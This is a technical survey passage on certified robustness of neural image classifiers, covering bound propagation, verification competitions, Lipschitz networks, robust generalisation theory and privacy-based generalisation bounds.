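Certificates based on noise need thousands of runs of the network and have a small chance of being wrong. Deterministic certificates avoid this chance of error because they are calculated from the network's weights, not from a sample of its outputs. One method, bound propagation, takes a set of inputs, such as every image within a given distance of one photograph, and calculates a range that must contain the network's outputs on all of them. The other, a Lipschitz certificate, uses a single number for the whole network to limit how fast the output can change as the input changes.

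### Both methods on a tiny network

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. The network's answer is the sign of y. At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units receive 1.5 and 0.5, so y = 1 and the answer is "positive". Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

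Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, one operation at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lower bound on y is then 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the upper bound is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. This proves that the answer cannot change, and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But the range is twice as wide as the true range of y. For y to equal 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in the first unit and 1.1 in the second at the same time.

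Linear bounds avoid this error by describing each unit as a function of the inputs instead of as a pair of numbers. Both units stay active throughout the allowed range, so ReLU has no effect and

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

The x₁ terms cancel, and y lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which is the true range.

To compute the Lipschitz certificate, we multiply the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The first layer stretches every vector by √2, ReLU never moves two points further apart, and the final subtraction stretches by at most √2. The product, 2, is a Lipschitz constant of the network, so moving the input by an ℓ2 distance r changes y by at most 2r. Since y = 1, its sign cannot change within a radius of 0.5. The nearest input with y = 0 is (1, 0), which is 0.5 away, so no larger radius could be certified here.

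A classifier with many labels produces one score for each label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general ℓ2 certificate, which is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. The √2 appears because a single change in the scores can lower the highest and raise the second highest at the same time.

### Undecided units and branch and bound

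Now let the attacker change each coordinate of the tiny network by up to 0.45. The input to the second unit, x₁ − x₂, then ranges from −0.4 to 1.4, so the unit may be on or off, and no single linear formula describes it. Linear relaxation traps such an undecided unit between two lines. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

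Any line αz with slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and a program can adjust α to make the final bound as tight as possible.

Here the upper line is 0.78(z + 0.4). The network subtracts this unit, so an upper bound on the unit gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.78(x₁ − x₂ + 0.4)

The right-hand side can fall to −0.10 over the allowed inputs. This lower bound is much tighter than the −0.8 from interval propagation, but it still doesn't prove that y is positive.

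Branch and bound closes the gap by considering the unit's two states separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit is on and y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, the unit is off and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. Since y is positive in both cases, the answer is certain. In a larger network, fixing one unit also tightens the bounds on later units. The program discards a case once its lower bound is positive, splits inconclusive cases again, and stops if it finds a real counterexample. For a ReLU network, this eventually produces a proof or a counterexample, so the verifier is complete.

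Complete verification can take a very long time, since k undecided units have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and co-authors that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Writing the logic puzzle 3-SAT as a network shows why it is hard. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The unit ReLU(1 − p − q − r) equals 1 if all three are false and 0 if the clause holds. The expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero only if p is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether any input makes all these terms zero is the same as solving the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method does.

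The worst case need not be typical. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers solved all of 100 random 3-SAT problems, which had up to 100 variables and were written as ReLU networks.

### How much verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for programs that check networks after training. Each instance has a network, a property to prove and a time limit, which ranged from 20 seconds to several minutes on many of the 2026 benchmarks. Each team chose among cloud machines of equal cost. Teams gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got none for running out of time. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best program on each benchmark scored 100, however many instances the benchmark had. The main track used the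 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, which together contained 467 networks and 3,373 instances.

Eleven teams entered 13 programs. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It had also won the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The program runs linear bound propagation on a graphics processor. The α in its name refers to bounds that it tightens by gradient ascent, and the β to a method for including the branching decisions in the bounds. It can also add constraints that rule out impossible combinations of states, and it passes some small networks to a general-purpose optimisation solver.

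In 2026 it solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck came second, solving 92.1% with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79.4% and 78.2%. A deliberately simple entry, which tried one kind of attack and then linear bounds without branching, solved 46.0%.

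The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Instances | Solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Fully connected, classifies encoded sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected, advises aircraft on collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 100 |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5 |
| Traffic signs | Convolutional, with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80.0 |
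| CIFAR-100 | Residual convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual convolutional | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional, classifies ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is large, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, which presumably leaves few units undecided. The transformers have only two or three layers, but they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so ReLU relaxations alone do not cover them. On the traffic-sign networks, the programs found counterexamples but proved no instance robust.

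Verification has become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

SafeNLP supplied almost a third of the instances behind the overall 93.8%, and without it the share falls to 90.9%. Several benchmarks also leave out instances that simple methods can solve, so the share is a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary test images. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a program called ACT claimed to prove all 200 instances and took the full score, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody refuted ACT's claims there, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

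### Training networks that are easier to verify

The number of undecided units depends on the weights, so training can make verification easier. Certified training propagates bounds through the network for each training example and computes the loss from the worst scores those bounds allow. It therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound.

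The best results currently come from interval propagation, the loosest of the common bounds. But a network trained only on interval bounds loses a lot of ordinary accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare methods that soften the requirement. SABR first runs an attack, then propagates only a small box around the point that the attack found. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses with a weight w:

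w · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − w) · (loss under attack)

Neither loss is a true upper bound any more, so a complete verifier has to supply the proof after training.

That check has become a bottleneck. For VNN-COMP, Kaulen trained networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. When the attacker could change every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255, or two brightness levels, one network had 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy, and a wider version had 85.4% and 60.3%. Either network could be the more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. Depending on the undecided images, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one.

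At 8/255 the narrower design had only 57.2% ordinary and 35.5% certified accuracy. Such pairs are hard to compare across methods, because each method can trade some of one accuracy for more of the other. Kaulen and colleagues therefore tuned each method automatically and compared the whole range of trade-offs. They found that many published results came from poorly tuned settings and that recent progress was smaller than reported, especially for larger perturbations. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

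### Building the Lipschitz constant into the network

Certifying a Lipschitz network requires no search after training. The product of layer norms also bounds the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network, but it is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their norms is 4. For ten such pairs in sequence, the true constant is still 1, while the bound is about a million.

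Orthogonal layers avoid this waste. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves every distance, and a product of such matrices has a norm of exactly 1. However, it is difficult to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. Penalising deviations from orthogonality is simple but gives no exact guarantee. Training can instead update an unrestricted matrix, which the network converts to an orthogonal one. Many of the conversion formulas are exact, but the conversion has to be repeated at every training step. Earlier Lipschitz networks were mostly small, and making them larger soon stopped helping.

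Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, move the weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, so they multiply the current matrix X by a small rotation:

X ← X · exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A

The exponential of such an A is always orthogonal, but computing it exactly takes a lot of computation. Large networks train with small steps, so A is small and the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are accurate enough. The errors still add up, so after each pass through the data the training program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

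An image network must also combine information from neighbouring positions, usually by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution moves the image and may change its sign, but does nothing else. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with a spatial shift. It moves one sixteenth of the channels one position left, one sixteenth right, one sixteenth up and one sixteenth down, and leaves the rest in place.

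Each block of the network computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

Here X is the block's input, S is the shift, and R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. R ensures that the shift does not always act on the same features. The learned values p encode position, and adding them, like adding b, does not change the distance between two inputs. The function σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, and at the end the network summarises each channel by the square root of its summed squares. Neither operation can increase a distance, so the network up to that point has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Without the shift, accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel reduces it to 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about position.

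A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself give useful certificates, since the scores may be nearly tied. The training loss therefore encourages the correct label's score to exceed the others, especially the highest of them, by a margin large enough for the target radius.

The table gives LipNeXt's accuracy in per cent. A radius of 36/255 is about 0.14.

| Dataset | Parameters | Synthetic images | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
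|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | No | 36/255 | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | Yes | 36/255 | 88.2 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | No | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | No | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
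| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii. On CIFAR-10, the largest radius they report is 108/255, or 0.42, at which their biggest network certifies 55.8%.

Increasing network size helps most when there is enough data. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255, from 45.9% to 43.3%, which is a case of robust overfitting. Adding images from a diffusion model raised the larger network's certified accuracy at 108/255 to 54.9%. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

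On ImageNet, LipNeXt improves certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by 8 percentage points at radius 1. At radius 36/255, it certifies 41.2%. The earlier BRONet, with only 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% without synthetic training images and 40.7% with them, so LipNeXt leads by 3.6 points or 0.5 points respectively. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on synthetic ImageNet images, and doing so might widen its lead over BRONet's best result.

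### Cost and strength compared with sampling

A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network, because the scores that give the label also give the radius. Cohen and colleagues' smoothing procedure takes about 100,000 runs. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. If p(x) is the probability of a label under noise of standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, and the usual smoothing radius follows. With smoothing, the constant is known exactly, but the scores have to be estimated by sampling.

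Smoothing takes more computation, but it still certifies more images at large radii. On ImageNet at radius 1, the denoised smoothing of Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% certified accuracy, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, it reached 65.5%, while LipNeXt can reach at most 55.8%, because that is its score at the smaller radius of 0.42. Smoothing also works with transformers, whose standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

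When complete verification finishes, it either proves robustness or finds an attack, whereas a Lipschitz certificate or smoothing vote that falls short leaves open whether an attack exists. But verification can take many minutes for one image, and the time is hard to predict. Neither complete verification nor a Lipschitz certificate has sampling error, although floating-point rounding can invalidate either.

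The better choice also depends on the attack. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.43. LipNeXt's ℓ2 certificates therefore cover this attack for at most 55.8% of images, while the MTL-IBP network, which was trained and verified for this attack, covers 66.0%. Conversely, a certificate for changes of up to 2/255 per value guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, whereas LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of images at the much larger radius of 36/255.

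## Why robust classifiers need more training data

A classifier can be robust on nearly every training image and still fail on many new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 47% of attacked ones. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, report about 96% accuracy on attacked training images in the same kind of experiment. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could cause more errors. But the network had clearly learned to resist the attack on its training images, and much of that resistance did not carry over to test images.

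### Two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt and colleagues explain the gap with a model simple enough to solve. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has d coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y·v and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector v is unknown and has length √d, so its coordinates have typical size 1. The noise σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

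One labelled example (x₁, y₁) is enough for high ordinary accuracy. A classifier can use w = y₁x₁, which is v plus noise, and label each new x by the sign of w·x. In this score, v contributes about d. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about σ²√d, a small fraction of d.

An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to r can prevent this cancellation by moving each one the full r in the most harmful direction. This shifts the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, and most of that sum comes from the noise in w.

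In an invented example, let d = 10,000, let every coordinate of v be 1 or −1, and let σ = 5. The signal in the score is about 10,000 and the noise about 2,550, so the one-example classifier misclassifies fewer than one in 1,000 new inputs. But at r = 0.5 the attacker can shift the score by about 20,000, so nearly every attack succeeds. If w is the average of yᵢxᵢ over ten examples, the attacker's shift falls to about 7,500 and robust accuracy exceeds 99%. If d rises to one million and σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy requires about 60 examples.

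Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for r up to a small constant, this averaging method can succeed with a number of examples proportional to r²√d. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about r²√d/log d examples, any algorithm's expected robust error is almost one half, no better than always giving the same label.

The proof of the lower bound treats v as random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. Given the n training examples, a new positive input follows a Gaussian centred on z, the average of the yᵢxᵢ shrunk towards zero. A new negative input follows the same Gaussian centred on −z. The attacker subtracts z from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

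The attack is allowed if no coordinate of z exceeds r. Each coordinate has standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore succeeds as long as n is below roughly r²σ²/(2 log d). Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the stated bound.

The result depends on how the data is distributed. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and a rounding layer reduced the data needed for robustness there, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

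Robust learning can require far more examples than in the Gaussian model. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem in which the number needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Every coordinate except the last is a random sign, and the label is an arbitrary function of these signs. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number. A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate has perfect ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero. Robust classification therefore requires learning the function itself, and each example gives only one entry of the function's table of values. With 50,000 training examples, 23 coordinates are enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51% for every learning algorithm, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

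Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this in real images. CIFAR-10 images hardly vary along some directions, yet those directions are enough for good ordinary accuracy. A robust classifier cannot use them, because a small perturbation can erase such small differences between images. Lipschitz networks could fit the training images robustly, so a lack of capacity does not explain their poor results on new images. More training data reliably improved those results.

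### Bounds for general classifiers

Local robustness does imply some generalisation. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of possible examples into K cells, fixed before training. Suppose that whenever a training example and a new example fall into the same cell, the model's losses on them differ by at most τ. If losses never exceed M, then with probability at least 1 − α the generalisation gap is at most

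τ + M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/α))/n)

The first term covers differences within cells, and the second covers the difference between each cell's share of the training sample and its true probability. If a classifier's answer is constant within a distance γ of every training input, τ is zero for cells of diameter below γ.

K, the number of cells, can be too large for the bound to be useful. Cutting each of ten input coordinates between 0 and 1 into ten intervals gives 10 billion cells, and the bound is vacuous without more than 10 billion examples. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) replaces K with quantities measured on the training sample, which made the bound exponentially better on common datasets. Both results bound the ordinary generalisation gap, but neither guarantees that a classifier will be robust on new inputs.

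For that, Yin and colleagues study Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. Twice this complexity, plus a small term for chance, bounds the gap for every function in the class if losses lie between 0 and 1. To bound the robust gap, they compute the complexity of the worst-case scores under attack. For linear classifiers whose weight vector has ℓ2 length at most W, an ℓ∞ attack of size r adds at most

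r · W · √(d/n)

and they prove that a term of this order is unavoidable. If W instead limits the sum of the absolute weights, the factor √d disappears, because that sum is exactly what an ℓ∞ attacker exploits. For neural networks with bounded layer norms, the complexity under attack again grows at least as √d, whereas known bounds without an attack grow only logarithmically with dimension. However, a high complexity shows only that some function in the class can have a large gap, and training might not select that function.

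*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) examines which classes of classifiers can be learned robustly at all. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that any classifier in the class that fits enough data will generalise, but this guarantee can fail under attack, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

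Their counterexample uses 3m separate balls, whose centres are the possible inputs and all have the label +1. Each classifier in the class answers +1 everywhere except at one point, a flaw, in each of m balls, and no two classifiers share a flaw. The data come only from the 2m balls in which one particular classifier has no flaws. A learner with m examples cannot tell which of the balls it has not seen are also among those 2m. If it must choose a classifier from the class, on average at least half of that classifier's flaws fall in balls that the data come from, so the expected robust error is at least 25%.

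But a majority vote of any three classifiers answers +1 everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. The vote is perfectly robust, although it does not belong to the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that majority voting can learn any class of finite VC dimension against any attack. Their method fits classifiers robustly to many small subsets of the data and combines them by majority vote. For linear classifiers, the number of examples it needs grows roughly with the square of the VC dimension, but for some classes the proven bound is exponential in the VC dimension.

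### Robust overfitting

Ordinary neural networks usually improve on test data, or at least get no worse, if training continues after they have fitted the training set. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust error on test images reaches a minimum soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rises while robust error on the training images keeps falling. The table gives the error under attack in per cent. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

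| Dataset | Attack | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

When training was stopped at the best point, the original adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues matched most of the gains reported for later methods. TRADES, a well-known successor, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 43.2%. The TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, and its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Weight penalties and standard ways of varying the images did no better than early stopping, and changing the size of the network did not stop the error from rising late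 in training.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that overfitting is much milder with an attack size of 2/255 than with 8/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging the weights over time only partly relieve.

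*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In the usual min-max problem, the attacker maximises the same smooth loss that training minimises, but the input with the highest loss may not be misclassified. The paper proposes an attacker that tries to raise a wrong label's score above the correct label's, while training still minimises the smooth loss. This eliminated robust overfitting in the paper's experiments. However, a model that no longer gets worse during training can still perform much better on training data than on test data.

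### Unlabelled and synthetic images

Much of the additional data does not need labels. A robust classifier must give the right label to the original input and must keep that label under attack, so

robust error ≤ ordinary error + share of inputs whose label an attack can change

Only the ordinary error depends on the true labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses such a split to prove that, with enough unlabelled examples, robust learning in the Gaussian model needs almost no more labelled examples than ordinary learning. A training method based on the split also improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, adding unlabelled images was the only remedy that beat early stopping, although test results then varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

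By 2021, larger networks and additional data had narrowed the gap between training and test robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) puts robust accuracy at that point at about 80% on training images and 60% on test images. Images generated by diffusion models are now a common supplement to the training data, and they also raised the certified accuracy of LipNeXt. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also train the classifier to use the diffusion model's internal representations of images. This consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the benefit added to that of the synthetic images.

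It is not obvious why synthetic images should help. If a generator learned only from the original n examples, its images add no information about the data distribution, and in the Gaussian model the lower bound would still apply. Presumably diffusion models have built-in assumptions that suit natural images, or ordinary adversarial training learns less from the original images than it could.

### The dispute over accuracy and robustness

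Robust networks usually classify fewer unperturbed images correctly than standard networks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) argued that this may be inevitable, using a distribution with one reliable feature and many weak ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reliable feature equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. The 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.05 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the label.

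An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can shift every mean of 0.05 to −0.05. The weak features then predict the wrong label as strongly as they predicted the right one. However much training data is available, a robust classifier has to rely on the first feature, which limits it to 95% accuracy, while an ordinary one gets nearly 100%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether accuracy and robustness must conflict on image datasets. If attacks of size r make the conflict unavoidable, some images of different classes should lie within 2r of each other. In CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220, about seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. The ratio was 8 for MNIST and 3.5 for SVHN. The only exceptions were a few duplicate images with conflicting labels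 and some very noisy images.

When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is accurate and robust, because an input moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other. The classifier also has a small Lipschitz constant around the data, because an input's distance to each class cannot change by more than the input moves.

This shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it. The nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible image of each class, while a learner has only a sample. Yang and colleagues concede that closer pairs may exist outside the datasets, though these must be rare. They found that the best-performing robust training methods all had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for two of them. The loss of accuracy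 on these benchmarks therefore seems to come more from learning with limited data than from a conflict in the data themselves. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which additional training data lower a robust model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

### How large a smooth model must be

A model may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. With n training examples, about n parameters are normally enough to fit every label. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about d times as many. For a model with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant L must be at least of the order of

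√(nd/p)

The proof compares the number of functions with the chance that any one of them fits the noisy labels. In high dimension, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs, so a given function matches one noisy label with probability about e^(−cd/L²), for some constant c, and all n labels with probability about e^(−cnd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so p must be at least of order nd/L² for one of them to fit.

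CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 input values each (d), so the law's estimate of nd parameters comes to about 150 million. This is only a rough guide, because the law does not fix the constants and natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The proof also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions are nearly constant on most inputs, which holds for Gaussian data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Both results concern fitting the training data, and a large model that fits them smoothly can still be wrong on new images.

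### Certified accuracy is an estimate

A certificate proves a fact about one image, but certified accuracy describes a whole population of images. Researchers estimate it from a test set, in which each of m images counts as 1 or 0, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance that the measured share differs from the true one by t or more is at most

2 · e^(−2mt²)

Setting this to 5% gives t = √(ln 40/(2m)). For 10,000 test images, the margin is about ±1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. For 500 images it is ±6.1 points, and for 100 images, the number used for the 2025 ImageNet scores for denoised smoothing, it is ±13.6. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the true share. The usual normal approximation gives ±1.0 points for 10,000 images and a share of 60%.

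The margin holds for one classifier, chosen without looking at the test images. If researchers compare 100 classifiers on the same 10,000 images and report the best, the margin must cover all 100 at once, which widens it to ±2.0 points. Randomised smoothing adds another error because each certificate may be wrong with a probability of 0.1%, which inflates the measured share by at most 0.1 points on average.

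All these margins also hold only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images the classifier will be used on. If the distribution changes, each certificate remains valid for its own image, because the proof depends only on the network and that image. But the certified accuracy can change by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A distance of 0.1 could reduce a certified accuracy of 60% to 50%. This distance is hard to estimate for images, and a new camera with a slightly different noise pattern could bring it close to its maximum of 1, at which the bound guarantees nothing.

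A certificate helps under distribution shift if the shift is small in the norm the certificate uses. Suppose a classifier is correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 60% of the original images, and a new camera moves each image by at most 0.2 in that norm without changing its true label. The ball of radius 0.3 around each moved image lies inside the ball of radius 0.5 around the original, so the classifier is correct and robust at radius 0.3 on at least 60% of the new images.

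In the lower-bound proof of Schmidt and colleagues, the attacker moves every input of a class by the same vector, which depends on the training data but not on the classifier. Too little training data can therefore make a classifier vulnerable to such a shift even when no attacker has studied the classifier. For larger or unknown shifts, certified accuracy must be measured again. Unlabelled images from the new source show how often the model issues a certificate, but not how often its answer is right. Estimating certified accuracy with the same margin of ±1.4 points requires another 10,000 labelled images.

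## Generalisation bounds from private training

Many generalisation bounds depend on how many different functions a model can represent, so they become weak for large networks. A bound based on differential privacy depends only on the training algorithm. It holds for any network size and data distribution, as long as the training examples are drawn independently from that distribution.

### Swapping one training record

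Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a short proof of the connection and credit the original idea to Frank McSherry. Take an (ε, δ)-private learner M, a loss f between 0 and 1, and a training set S of n independent examples. Let S′ be the same set with a fresh example in place of zᵢ. The two sets are neighbours, so the bound on expectations from the PixelDP proof gives

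E f(M(S); zᵢ) ≤ e^ε · E f(M(S′); zᵢ) + δ

As in the stability argument of Hardt and colleagues, averaging over all i turns the left side into the expected training loss and the right side into the expected loss on new data. Training loss is therefore at most e^ε times the loss on new data, plus δ, and the same argument works with the two losses exchanged. Since neither loss exceeds 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most

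e^ε − 1 + δ

With negligible δ, the bound is 0.105 at ε = 0.1, or about ten percentage points of accuracy. At ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

The second-to-last step is more informative when the training loss is small. At ε = 1, a learner with an expected training error of 5% has an expected error of at most 13.6% on new data. The final step is also looser than necessary. The expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1 differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, which DP limits to (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), the same expression that limits membership inference. The gap is then at most 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1.

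All of these bounds apply to the generalisation gap averaged over many training sets. A learner could have an average gap near zero and still overfit badly on some training sets, so researchers later looked for bounds that hold with high probability.

### Reusing a holdout set

Analysts usually measure a model's error on a holdout set, which is labelled data kept out of training. If they fix k models in advance, the number of holdout examples needed to measure all k errors to within τ grows only as log(k)/τ². But they usually look at one result before choosing what to try next, for example when they tune a model's settings or enter a competition with a public leaderboard. The later models then depend on the holdout set, and Bassily and colleagues note that plain averages over that set can need about k/τ² examples.

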